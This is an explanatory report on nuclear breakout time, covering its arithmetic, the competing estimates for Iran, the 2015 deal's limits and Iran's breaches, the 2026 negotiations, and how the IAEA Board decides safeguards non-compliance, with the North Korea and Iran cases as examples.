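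The American Nuclear Society, which represents the profession, replied that building an explosive from this fuel would be very complex, and impossible with some types of it. It also objected to the United States redefining the limit on its own, at around 10 to 12%. Jill Hruby, then head of the US nuclear security agency, responded by planning a National Academies study. According to IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), Hruby listed reactor type, enrichment level, quantity and fuel form as the factors that matter. Her list again includes quantity alongside enrichment, roughly as Hafstad did in 1954.

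The 20% line is a convention with some basis in physics. Bombs become impractical at low enough enrichment, but the exact number was a compromise with reactor designers. The line works well as a rule because inspectors can measure enrichment and everyone already knows the limit. But it is a poor measure of distance from a bomb, because nine-tenths of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb is already done by 19.9%, which still counts as "low-enriched".

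### Dividing the work by the capacity

In its simplest form,

breakout time = separative work still needed / separative work the plant can do per year

Breakout time depends on how much enrichment work remains and how fast a country can do it. The size of the country's uranium stock and its enrichment level determine the remaining work. The speed depends on the number of centrifuges (machines that separate the isotopes by spinning uranium gas) and the output of each. A former US nuclear security official, in Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), compares these inputs to sliders. Negotiators can let a country keep more uranium without changing its breakout time if it gives up enough centrifuges.

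For example, the 2015 deal let Iran operate about 5,000 of its first-generation centrifuges, the IR-1. If each does 0.9 SWU a year, together they do 4,500. Producing one significant quantity from natural uranium takes about 5,400 SWU, so the breakout time is 5,400 / 4,500 = 1.2 years, or a little over 14 months.

If the plant starts with the 300 kg of uranium gas at 3.67% that the deal also allowed, some of the work is already done. The gas contains about 203 kg of uranium, and each kilogram took about 4.7 SWU to make, for a total of roughly 940 SWU. The remaining 4,400 SWU or so would take just under 12 months. With about 1,100 kg of this gas, the plant would need no natural uranium, and the time would fall to about five months. The table shows how many months 5,000 centrifuges would need under different assumptions.

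| Output per centrifuge (SWU a year) | No stock | 300 kg at 3.67% | 1,100 kg at 3.67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 17 months | 14 months | 6 months |
| 0.9 | 14 months | 12 months | 5 months |
| 1.0 | 13 months | 11 months | 5 months |

The US government also put the deal's breakout time at one year, but the match is partly luck. The simple formula assumes that centrifuges work together perfectly, which shortens its estimate, and that the country installs no more of them after it starts, which lengthens it.

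*Coming Up Short*, on the blog strategicsimplicity (2026), shows how much breakout time depends on installing centrifuges. In its deliberately crude model, Iran starts from the deal's limits and adds two groups of about 170 centrifuges a month. Iran has enough 3.67% uranium after seven months and needs nearly two more months to enrich it to 90%. Reconfiguring the plant brings the total closer to a year.

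The post then repeats the calculation with the abilities Iran had shown by 2025, when it could install about six groups of centrifuges a month, with each centrifuge doing about 6 SWU a year. Under the same limits on stock and centrifuges, breakout now takes four to five months. Starting with no installed centrifuges and no enriched uranium, it would take only six to seven. This assumes that Iran has the centrifuges in storage or can build them fast enough. After two bombing campaigns, nobody outside the country knows whether that is true. But if the assumption is even roughly right, limits on stocks and installed centrifuges could not restore a one-year breakout time, even if they were set at zero. Writing with Nate Swanson in Foreign Affairs, the same author attributes the change to technical knowledge that "cannot be bombed away".

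### Why published estimates differ

Estimates for Iran have ranged from more than a year to zero. Much of that range reflects real changes in its programme, but analysts have also produced different estimates for the same centrifuges. Heinonen wrote *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* for the Washington Institute in 2015, before negotiators finished the deal. *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, by Albright and Burkhard of the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, calculates figures for 2016 and February 2020. An earlier estimate by the same institute appears in a 2015 critique from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), another American think tank.

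| Estimate | Centrifuges | Stock of low-enriched uranium gas | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Institute, proposed deal | 6,500 IR-1 | 500 kg | 7–8 months |
| Institute for Science and International Security, cited by FPRI | 6,000 IR-1 | 500 kg | 12 months |
| US government, final deal | 5,060 IR-1 | 300 kg | 12 months |
| Albright and Burkhard, final deal | 5,060 IR-1, plus stored IR-1s | 300 kg | 12.4 months |
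| Albright and Burkhard, final deal | The same, plus 1,000 stored IR-2m | 300 kg | 7–8 months |
| Albright and Burkhard, February 2020 | Installed IR-1s, plus stored IR-1s and IR-2m | About 1,110 kg | 3.8 months |

The US government's estimate of one year and Heinonen's of seven to eight months differ because they are for different deals. Heinonen assumed more centrifuges, a larger stock and an output of 1 SWU per machine. With those inputs, the simple formula gives about seven months. The 3.8-month figure is lower because Iran had exceeded the deal's limits by 2020.

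The first two rows describe almost the same plant, so the gap of at least four months between them is a real disagreement. Heinonen's figures are close to the result of dividing the enrichment work needed by the centrifuges' output. Albright's institute adjusts its results using computer simulations, developed with centrifuge experts at the University of Virginia, that account for breakages and the inefficiency of small, imperfect plants. Albright and Burkhard argue that calculations without such corrections seriously underestimate breakout times for a programme like Iran's.

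The estimates of 12.4 months and seven to eight months differ because of the IR-2m, a more productive centrifuge. Iran had put about 1,000 of them in storage, and the US Department of Energy assumed they would stay there during a breakout. Albright and Burkhard thought Iran was more likely to reinstall them early. They complain that supporters of the deal did not want to discuss this possibility publicly, since the headline figure was twelve months. Iran reinstalled some of these machines soon after it began to breach the deal in July 2019, so Albright and Burkhard seem to have been right.

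Their estimate for February 2020 ranges from 3.1 to 4.6 months, mainly because they knew only roughly how enriched part of the stock was. If it averaged 4.5%, Iran had enough to make a bomb's worth without using any natural uranium. If it averaged 3.5%, Iran was about 140 kg short and would have to enrich some natural uranium from the beginning. The 4.6-month figure also includes about three weeks for setting up. For June 2020, the Arms Control Association reported estimates of three to six months.

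Older estimates were further apart. FPRI mentions two from 2009 for 3,000 IR-1 centrifuges enriching natural uranium at Fordow, Iran's underground plant. Albright and a colleague thought it would take about a year, while two analysts at the Federation of American Scientists thought it would take four. If the task requires 5,400 SWU, the first estimate implies 1.8 SWU per machine a year and the second implies 0.45. Heinonen later put the machines' actual average between those rates, at 0.75 to 1. In a dispute over the Natanz plant, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Correcting the Record* accused its opponents of calculating output from a single 74-day period, as if all 4,000 centrifuges had run throughout.

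Analysts also disagree about what counts as breakout. Some require 25 kg of uranium-235 and others 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, which contains about a tenth less uranium-235. Whether the uranium has to reach 90% matters much more. The US estimate of as little as a week in 2022 was for weapons-grade uranium, and International Business Times' *Iran Can Make Material For One Nuclear Bomb In Just 12 Days* reports a later Pentagon figure. But the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* puts the time at zero because the institute already counts 60% uranium as bomb material. An agreement that used breakout time as a trigger would therefore have to specify the whole calculation, since either side could otherwise change the result by months just by changing the assumptions.

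### Detection time plus action time

Whether a given breakout time is long enough depends on how fast other governments can respond. Heinonen's benchmark is that it should cover the detection time and the action time, meaning the time needed to bring the country back into compliance:

breakout time > detection time + action time

The *response window* is the breakout time left for action after detection. If Iran enriched openly, Heinonen expected inspectors to notice within about two weeks at worst. The IAEA would then confirm the finding with Iran, and its board would need another week or two to act, for example by referring the case to the Security Council. With a breakout time of seven or eight months, governments would still have about six months left.

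Concealment would use up much more of the time. Inspectors would depend on particle samples, and the first results would take at least two months. If these showed higher enrichment, a second set of samples and Iran's explanations would take at least another month. Heinonen thought this would leave other governments only three or four months, which he called "extremely short". A dispute about what the agreement meant could use up those months too.

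A country can also shorten its breakout time before it openly breaks any rule, which Heinonen calls *creep-out*. For example, under the 2013 interim deal, Iran was supposed to keep its stock of 3.5% uranium gas below 7.5 tonnes, but no IAEA report up to the time Heinonen wrote showed it below that amount. FPRI describes how a government could deliberately exceed such a limit while reporting a fault at the plant that converts its gas or a delay in shipping the gas abroad. The stock could go well over the limit before anyone was sure of the government's intentions.

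The benchmark also uses a single response time for every kind of action, although bombing a plant takes far less time than negotiating or making sanctions hurt. FPRI estimated that the United States or Israel would need only a few weeks to do whatever damage they could to Iran's enrichment plants. It saw little use for the extra months because it doubted that a government already racing for a nuclear weapon would change its mind. It suggested that a short breakout time might deter Iran better, since Iran would expect bombing rather than a long negotiation.

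The point about deterrence is hard to test, and it has a large drawback, because a short window leaves governments no time to check whether an alarm is false. FPRI is more persuasive about location. It expected Iran to make bomb material under the mountain at Fordow, where air strikes might fail, rather than at the more exposed Natanz plant. The best time to stop such an effort would be while Iran was moving equipment into the tunnels, which might be months before the breakout time ran out. Few governments would go to war over that step.

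### What the figure leaves out

Supporters and opponents of the 2015 deal have made some of the same criticisms of breakout time. The most common is that people hear "three months to a bomb" when the figure covers only the time needed to produce the uranium. The Arms Control Association, which supported the deal, cites a leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 that Iran could produce the material in six months but would need about two years to build a bomb. The association worries that confusing the two makes the danger look more immediate than it is and could help justify a military strike.

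How much time weaponisation adds depends on when it is done relative to enrichment. In 2015 US intelligence thought that weaponisation would take Iran about a year, the same as the breakout time under the deal. The Congressional Research Service notes that officials assumed Iran could enrich and weaponise at the same time, so the total was also about a year. On that assumption, cutting the breakout time from a year to a week would not bring the first bomb any closer. But if a government finished weaponisation first, as the IAEA's conversion times assume, outsiders might see nothing alarming until the final week.

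Critics also doubt that any government would break out for a single bomb. FPRI points out that Iran would need to test one and would then have none left, and that North Korea's first tests went badly. A more realistic goal of several bombs would take longer and be easier to detect. This objection was good in 2015, when each further bomb meant months of enrichment, but it is much weaker for a country with a large stock of uranium enriched to 60%. Goldston estimates that a single group of 175 advanced centrifuges could produce one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium from such a stock every 25 days, and several groups would be proportionally faster.

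A more serious omission is secret plants, because the usual figure assumes that the country uses its declared ones, where inspectors are most likely to notice. US intelligence long thought that Iran was more likely to use secret plants, which Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* (2015) calls *sneak-out*. Heinonen warned that Iran could also combine the two, taking low-enriched uranium from a known plant and finishing the enrichment at a small hidden one. Outsiders had failed for years to notice the Soviet centrifuge programme, and North Korea's advanced centrifuge plant had also surprised them.

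A long breakout time at declared plants therefore doesn't guarantee much warning. The limits that produce it still help, because a secret plant takes longer to make bomb material when its feed is less enriched. Iran Watch, a website run by the Wisconsin Project, calculated that one hypothetical secret site could make enough material for five bombs in about two weeks from uranium enriched to 60%, five months from uranium enriched to 5%, or sixteen months from natural uranium. A cap on declared stocks can slow such a plant, provided inspectors can tell whether any of the declared material is missing.

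The calculation also doesn't account for a government's intentions. The Arms Control Association notes that "every country has a breakout timeline," and a country with a large civilian enrichment industry might have a very short one. Iran's fell from a year to a few months between 2019 and 2020. But Iran announced its breaches to the IAEA in advance, kept them reversible and offered to undo them in return for sanctions relief, which the association took as evidence that it was bargaining. A 2020 State Department report also found that Iran wasn't doing the work needed to develop a weapon.

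### The case for using it anyway

Albright and Burkhard describe breakout time as a realistic worst case, not a forecast, which is useful when nobody can assign probabilities to what a government will do. Their estimate allows for broken machines and inefficient plants but leaves out the many other delays Iran's programme has suffered, since Iran might avoid them next time. They answer the complaint about weaponisation by arguing that the steps for turning the material into a weapon are hard to detect, so governments have to stop a country before it gets the material and need to know how fast it could produce it.

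A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that breakout time was "a useful analytic framework" for negotiating the technical limits. It gave negotiators a common unit for trading off limits on stockpile size, enrichment level and centrifuge numbers. The official said that it also helped in "selling" the deal politically. FPRI considers this political use the main reason for what it calls a fixation on a meaningless number, and quotes a former White House arms control coordinator who said much the same.

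A breakout time is more useful for comparing two sets of limits than for predicting when a country could have a bomb, because many of the uncertain assumptions affect both sides of a comparison in similar ways. An analyst who misjudges losses in the plant can still be right that halving the stock would add months. Someone deciding whether to bomb a country next week needs the actual date, as well as information about weaponisation, hidden plants and intentions.

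Even comparisons depend on measured inputs. Inspectors lost the ability to monitor Iran's centrifuge production in early 2021. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) still puts the stock of uranium enriched to up to 60% at 440.9 kg, but that is the IAEA's estimate for the day the bombing started in June 2025. The agency still could not verify the stock in November 2026, according to International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026). Iran Watch's estimates of the time Iran would need for a small arsenal after the 2025 strikes range from less than a month, if it can recover most of its uranium and some centrifuges, to several years, if it can recover little or nothing.

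## What did the Iran deal limit, and what became of the limits?

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Before the deal, Iran needed two to three months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, according to a Congressional Research Service report. American negotiators wanted to extend that time to a year.

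A one-year breakout time was an American objective and one of the deal's main selling points in Washington, as Brewer explains in *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* (2021), but it appears nowhere in the deal. It would have made a poor treaty limit because nobody can measure breakout time directly. The negotiators instead worked backwards from one year to limits on things inspectors can check: the enrichment level, the amount of uranium and the number of centrifuges.

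### The limits and their expiry dates

*Annex I*, the technical part of the deal between Iran and the E3/EU+3 (diplomats' name for the other parties), sets out the limits. Most of the periods they covered began on 16 January 2016, when the deal took effect.

| Commitment | Duration | Due to end |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges enriching uranium | 10 years | January 2026 |
| No enrichment above 3.67% | 15 years | January 2031 |
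| No more than 300 kg of uranium gas at 3.67%, or the equivalent | 15 years | January 2031 |
| No enrichment at Fordow, the underground plant | 15 years | January 2031 |
| No plutonium separation | 15 years | January 2031 |
| IAEA monitoring of key centrifuge parts | 20 years | January 2036 |
| IAEA monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |
| No work on several technologies for nuclear explosives | No end date | – |

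The first three limits gave a breakout time of a year only if Iran kept all of them. The permitted 300 kg of gas contained only 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of what the IAEA counts as a bomb's worth, so Iran would have had to enrich a lot of natural uranium as well. The same 300 kg at 20% would have been more than enough for a bomb, and 5,000 IR-1s could have finished enriching it in about six weeks. Without a cap on centrifuges, keeping the stock small wouldn't have helped much, because by the simple formula 20,000 IR-1s could have made a bomb's worth from natural uranium in less than four months.

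### Trading one limit against another

The table shows combinations of uranium and centrifuges that give a breakout time of exactly twelve months, if each IR-1 does 0.9 SWU a year:

| Permitted stock of gas at 3.67% | Permitted IR-1 centrifuges |
|---|---|
| None | 6,000 |
| 300 kg | 4,950 |
| 600 kg | 3,900 |
| 1,100 kg | 2,150 |

At this rate, Iran would have to give up 350 centrifuges for every extra 100 kg of gas it kept. The actual deal, with 5,060 centrifuges and 300 kg, is close to the second row. Iran could also have chosen advanced centrifuges that each do 6 SWU a year, but then it could have kept only about 740 of them alongside the 300 kg.

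In practice, limits on centrifuges and limits on uranium are harder to trade against each other, because each side values them differently. A government that has told its public it will never dismantle its centrifuges may prefer to give up uranium. But a country that ships out its uranium and keeps its centrifuges can replace the uranium sooner than it might seem, and stored centrifuges are quicker to reinstall than new ones are to build. The deal left Iran's surplus centrifuges in a hall at Natanz under IAEA monitoring.

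### What inspectors could check

Iran also accepted much closer monitoring than its ordinary safeguards agreement required. Under *Annex I*, inspectors could visit the Natanz enrichment plant daily on request. Electronic monitors measured the enrichment level as the gas flowed, and electronic seals transmitted their status.

The deal's longest-lasting measures targeted secret enrichment plants. Such a plant needs uranium and centrifuges, so inspectors tracked both supplies from the beginning. They could follow all ore concentrate to the conversion plant and count every rotor tube and bellows, two essential centrifuge parts. To equip a secret plant, Iran would have had to divert material from these monitored supplies or build a second, hidden supply chain.

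The deal set a timetable for access to suspicious sites that Iran had not declared. If Iran and the IAEA could not agree on access within 14 days of a request, a commission of the eight parties had up to seven days to advise on a solution, and Iran then had three days to carry it out, for a maximum of 24 days. The commission needed five votes to advise on a solution. The United States, the three European governments and the EU together had five, until the United States left and the others were one vote short.

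### While Iran kept the limits

The Arms Control Association's *Iran Announces New Nuclear Deal Breach* reports that before the deal, Iran had installed about 18,000 IR-1 centrifuges and about 1,000 of more advanced types. About 10,200 of the IR-1s were enriching uranium. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, reports that Iran then removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, got rid of 98% of its enriched uranium and stopped enriching at Fordow. Iran also removed the core of its Arak reactor, which could have made weapons-grade plutonium.

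The US government estimated that breakout time rose to a year under the deal. Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018 and brought back sanctions. Iran still stayed within the limits on its enriched uranium stock and enrichment level for more than a year afterwards. The limits had worked as designed until then, but they were designed on the assumption that Iran would get something in return for observing them.

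### How Iran passed the limits

On 8 May 2019, a year after the withdrawal, Iran announced that it would stop carrying out some of its commitments. It claimed a right to do so under paragraphs 26 and 36 of the deal, according to the IAEA (2020). IAEA inspectors recorded what followed in a series of reports, beginning with *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019).

| Date | What Iran did |
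|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | Exceeded the stock limit, with 205.0 kg of uranium against a permitted 202.8 kg |
| 8 July 2019 | Enriched above 3.67%, to about 4.5% |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow |
| 5 January 2020 | Renounced the cap on centrifuges, the last operational limit |
| 4 January 2021 | Began enriching to up to 20% at Fordow |
| 23 February 2021 | Stopped implementing the deal altogether, including the extra inspections |
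| 17 April 2021 | Was enriching to up to 60% at Natanz, as inspectors verified that day |

The first breach put Iran 2.2 kg of uranium, or about 1%, over the limit. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, told reporters it was planned, according to Iran News Daily. A week later Iran notified the IAEA of the higher enrichment level, and the agency's electronic monitors confirmed it the next day. In August 2019 The Iran Primer, a reference site of the US Institute of Peace, called the breaches reversible and too small to change breakout time much.

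Later steps were larger, and two of them came soon after attacks on Iran's programme. *Iran tells IAEA it plans to enrich uranium to up to 20%* reports that parliament passed the law requiring 20% enrichment after the country's leading nuclear scientist was killed. Iran blamed Israel. An explosion damaged Natanz in April 2021, and within days Iran was enriching uranium to nearly 60% for the first time. *Iran produces first batch of 60% enriched uranium* (2021), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, presents that batch as proof that enrichment had continued despite sabotage. According to the IAEA's April 2021 report, Iran declared an enrichment level of 55.3% on the day inspectors verified the new process.

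By October 2021 Brewer put the breakout time at a couple of months. In March 2022 the official American estimate was as little as one week. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said it was one or two weeks in a July 2024 interview that Iran Watch reproduces. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate in May 2025 was "probably less than one week".

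Estimated breakout time hardly changed between 2022 and 2025, although Iran's programme kept growing. Once the first bomb's worth of material is only days away, the figure can't fall much further, and it doesn't show how many bombs could follow. From December 2024, Iran fed uranium enriched to 20%, instead of 5%, into Fordow's most productive centrifuges. This raised the plant's output of 60% uranium to over 34 kg a month, according to the IAEA's May 2025 report. A bomb requires about 42 kg at that level, so one plant was adding enough material for another bomb roughly every five weeks, which the breakout time alone didn't show.

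### The 440.9 kilograms

The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. The figure was reliable for that date because inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the uranium. The remaining 8 kg is an estimate based on information from Iran and on how the plants had been running.

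News reports usually add that this is enough for about ten bombs. The calculation multiplies the stock by its enrichment level and divides by the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg of uranium-235:

440.9 kg × 0.60 / 25 kg = 10.6

This estimate is slightly high, because it assumes that every kilogram is enriched to the full 60% and that further enrichment loses no uranium-235. With realistic losses, the answer is nine or ten. "Ten bombs" here means ten significant quantities of uranium, as Iran had not built any bombs.

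The 440.9 kg figure can't be compared directly with the deal's 300 kg limit, because it is the weight of the uranium alone, while the limit was the weight of the gas, which is only about two-thirds uranium. The permitted stock contained 7.4 kg of uranium-235, and the 60% stock contained about 265 kg, or 36 times as much.

Iran also had other enriched uranium, including 184.1 kg at up to 20% and about six tonnes at up to 5%. The six tonnes held up to 300 kg of uranium-235, more than the 60% stock did, but needed far more enrichment. According to a November 2024 US intelligence report cited by the Congressional Research Service, the whole stockpile was enough for "more than a dozen" weapons.

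### What each breach led to

None of the limits carried a penalty that took effect when Iran passed it. Annex I sets the numbers, but a party that objected to a breach had to start a dispute process. Britain, France and Germany did so on 14 January 2020, according to another IAEA report. That was more than six months after the first breach and nine days after Iran had renounced its last operational limit. Their delay was understandable because they still wanted to save the deal, the United States had left first, and punishing Iran for 2.2 kg of uranium could have ended it.

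Detecting the breaches of July 2019 took about a day because Iran had announced them. Governments had a long time to respond, but this did not help because they could not agree on what to do.

Iran used the small steps to bargain, spacing them out so that each put some pressure on the Europeans and left room for another. When it dropped the centrifuge cap in January 2020, it promised in its *Fifth Step Statement* to keep cooperating with the IAEA and offered to return to its obligations if the other side lifted sanctions, Trend reported. A year later, as enrichment to 20% began, an Iranian statement carried by SpaceWar still called the measures "fully reversible" if everyone complied.

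Iran could dilute or export the uranium and take down the centrifuges, but it could not undo what its engineers had learned. Brewer notes that before the deal Iran had little experience with advanced centrifuges and would probably have relied on IR-1s in a breakout. Running the advanced machines at scale gave it confidence in them. Iran had also learned to enrich uranium from 5% to 60% in one step. In 2021 it made small amounts of uranium metal, which the deal had banned for 15 years because a bomb's core needs uranium in that form.

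American officials later told the Congressional Research Service that even if Iran fully returned to the limits, its breakout time would be less than a year. To restore a one-year breakout time, Brewer writes, the United States would have needed Iran to accept fewer centrifuges or a smaller stock of enriched uranium than the 2015 deal allowed. He expected Iran to refuse, with some reason, because it had never agreed to a one-year breakout time.

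The limits also had different standing in law. In comments to the IAEA in June 2025, the Government of Iran argued that the NPT does not prohibit enrichment to 60% and that its stock was under the agency's monitoring. The first claim is correct. The limit Iran had exceeded was in an agreement that the United States had already abandoned. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, objected on different grounds, and Brewer quotes him as saying that "only countries making bombs" enrich to that level.

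### The case for the deal and the case against it

The Arms Control Association argued in 2015 that a realistic agreement could make breakout slower, easier to detect and less attractive, but not impossible, because Iran already had the necessary science and industry. A one-year breakout time helped, as did monitoring ore and centrifuge parts, which made a secret plant harder to supply. Brewer adds that there was "nothing magical" about twelve months. He thought that with the deal's monitoring in place, the United States could almost certainly detect a breakout and respond within a few months.

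Opponents objected most to the expiry dates. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, warned that Iran could start building advanced centrifuges in year eight and would have a "surge capacity" ready when the first period ended. The numbers in Annex I support this. Iran could make up to 400 advanced centrifuges a year from the end of year eight, at first without rotors (the parts that spin), for a total of 800 by the end of year ten. If each did 6 SWU a year once complete, all 800 could do about 4,800, slightly more than the 5,060 permitted IR-1s combined. Installing them would have roughly halved the breakout time.

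Supporters replied that Iran could not install advanced centrifuges all at once. The deal's main text describes a "gradual evolution, at a reasonable pace" after the first eight years, and the Arms Control Association expected agreed limits on advanced machines to hold total capacity steady through year 13. But the Congressional Research Service dates the start of the decline in breakout time to January 2026, when the first restrictions were due to expire. Both sides were reading the same schedule and disagreed mainly about whether Iran would have changed by the end of it, or would at least have less reason to want a bomb.

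The record can't settle that, because the deal collapsed before any of the main limits expired. It does weaken the case for leaving when the United States did. Critics feared a very short breakout time after 2026, and Iran had one by 2022. The United States had eight years left to negotiate a longer limit, and by leaving it gave up both the existing limit and that time. Still, the critics were right that the deal was fragile. The one-year breakout time depended on every future American president and Iranian leader wanting to keep it, so it offered less protection than the calculated figure suggested.

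### The talks in 2026

The limits are now part of negotiations to end a war. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire followed on 8 April. By June the nuclear talks had narrowed to enrichment limits, the uranium stockpile, the dismantling of key sites and snap inspections, according to Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026).

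The United States and Iran signed a memorandum on 18 June. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that the draft required Iran, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The negotiators missed the 17 August deadline for a final agreement.

Diluting Iran's 60% enriched uranium to 3.67% with natural uranium would raise the enrichment work remaining for each bomb from about 125 SWU to about 1,900. But it would also produce nearly nine tonnes of 3.67% material, more than 40 times the 2015 cap. Iran would first have to recover the 60% stock. In March its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said it was "under the rubble" and that there was "no plan" to dig it out.

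The strictest proposal on enrichment is a complete ban, which American negotiators had already demanded in 2025. A ban has a practical advantage because any enrichment would be a breach, so inspectors wouldn't have to argue about percentages. But Iran insists on its right to enrich, and even a ban might not restore a one-year breakout time, given how quickly Iran was able to install advanced centrifuges by 2025.

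Vice President JD Vance asked for something less definite on 6 October, a "meaningful" reduction in enrichment capacity. Murphy notes that it is unclear what he meant. Taken literally, a reduction would leave Iran with some capacity, but how much depends on the starting point. Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed at its declared plants before the 2025 bombing, but the attacks destroyed or badly damaged those plants, and officials on both sides have said that Iran has not resumed enriching. Cutting capacity by half would leave a large programme if measured from the level before the bombing, but might leave very little if measured from what survived. The 2015 negotiators avoided this problem by specifying a number of centrifuges.

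Early in November, The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran talks progress, but nuclear disputes remain* described some progress through Qatari mediation, and *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reported that Trump was hinting that diplomacy could avert another major escalation. On 11 November, RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that Iran was refusing to send its stock of enriched uranium abroad, which it had done under the 2015 deal. By 21 November the talks had stalled over that stock, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026).

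In the newest statement, from 6 December, Araghchi offered to negotiate if the United States showed it was sincere, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). He wanted Washington either to meet seven Iranian demands or to take confidence-building steps that would allow technical talks about them. He also said Iran was better prepared for a new war than it had been for the last one.

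## Who decides that a nuclear obligation has been breached, and on what evidence?

If the United States and Iran agree on new limits, somebody will have to decide whether Iran is keeping to them. The parties to the 2015 deal judged breaches themselves, and they disagreed. The older obligation under the NPT, to keep nuclear material in peaceful use and let inspectors check it, has a standing procedure. IAEA staff collect the evidence, one group of governments votes on whether it shows a breach, and another decides how to respond.

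### From an anomaly to the Security Council

The procedure comes from the IAEA's founding Statute and from the safeguards agreement that each state signs. A case that goes all the way passes through five stages:

1. Inspectors find something that doesn't fit the state's declarations, such as uranium particles at a site it never declared. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, calls this an anomaly if it could point to diversion, and a mere discrepancy if it is easy to clear up.
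2. The Secretariat, the agency's permanent staff, asks the state to explain. If the state failed to declare something, it has to show that the failure had nothing to do with diversion.
3. If the answers don't hold up, the director general reports to the Board of Governors, on which 35 member states sit.
4. The Board votes. It can call on the state to take steps that are "essential and urgent", and it can find the state in non-compliance.
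5. The Board reports the finding to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

The Statute obliges the Board to make that report, as Carlson and colleagues explain, but sets no deadline. The state cannot appeal the Board's finding. It can take other disputes about its safeguards agreement to arbitration, but the IAEA's model agreement excludes disputes about such findings.

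### The "not able to verify" standard

These agreements follow *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, which IAEA members negotiated in the early 1970s. Under paragraph 19, the Board may report a state once it concludes that inspectors are "not able to verify" that the state has diverted no nuclear material to explosives. The Board doesn't have to show that the state has a weapons programme, or even that it moved any material out of peaceful use.

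The negotiators chose this wording because they doubted that anyone could prove diversion in practice. Carlson points out that inspectors are unlikely to find a finished weapon. If the Board needed proof, a government could avoid a finding by cleaning up a site or keeping inspectors away from it, but under paragraph 19, keeping them away can itself lead to a finding.

Taken literally, the standard would allow a finding against nearly every state, since accounting at a large reprocessing plant can't rule out the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium even in a normal year. But the Board must consider how much assurance inspections have already provided, and it must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure the Board. Carlson adds that a finding of actual diversion requires stronger evidence, enough to make diversion more likely than not.

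That still leaves the Board a lot of discretion, because neither the Statute nor the agreements define non-compliance. By 2022 the Board had reported Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. It did not report South Korea in 2004 or Egypt a few years later, although both had failed to make required declarations and the Board considered the breaches very serious. Carlson attributes the breaches to poor training, weak regulators and misunderstandings. That may well be right, but both governments were also close to the United States, and Iran could fairly ask whether the Board would have accepted the same excuses from it.

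### North Korea from 1992 to 1994

North Korea brought its safeguards agreement into force in April 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors then took samples at its reprocessing plant in Yongbyon. Some of the plutonium in any sample slowly decays into americium. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount present shows how long ago the plutonium was reprocessed. The samples pointed to at least three rounds of reprocessing, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also didn't match the waste that had supposedly come from the same batch.

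So the declaration was false, but the samples couldn't show whether North Korea was hiding grams of plutonium or kilograms. Inspectors hoped to find out from the waste, and American satellite photographs suggested that North Korea had concealed two waste sites. In February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, requested a *special inspection*, which lets inspectors go beyond the places they routinely visit. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance by 28 votes to 2, and also found that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted.

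The case had reached the Security Council quickly, within a year of the first inspections. In May 1993 the Council called on North Korea to comply and to reconsider its withdrawal. The resolution imposed no sanctions, but China still abstained. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it was due to take effect. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors set aside the rods they needed to work out how much plutonium the reactor had made. The United States was preparing sanctions when former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and restarted negotiations.

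In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, under IAEA monitoring, in return for fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material. North Korea did not have to settle the dispute over its past plutonium, which had led to the Board's finding, until much of the work on those reactors was complete. The work never got that far, and the dispute remained unresolved. The freeze was still valuable, because it kept Yongbyon from producing more plutonium for eight years.

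### The Board's votes on Iran

The Board has found Iran in non-compliance twice, almost twenty years apart.

| Date | What the Board did | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Found non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 February 2006 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 June 2025 | Found non-compliance again, but postponed the report | 19 | 3 | 11 |
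| 20 November 2025 | Demanded full cooperation | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Recalled the 2025 finding and demanded access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

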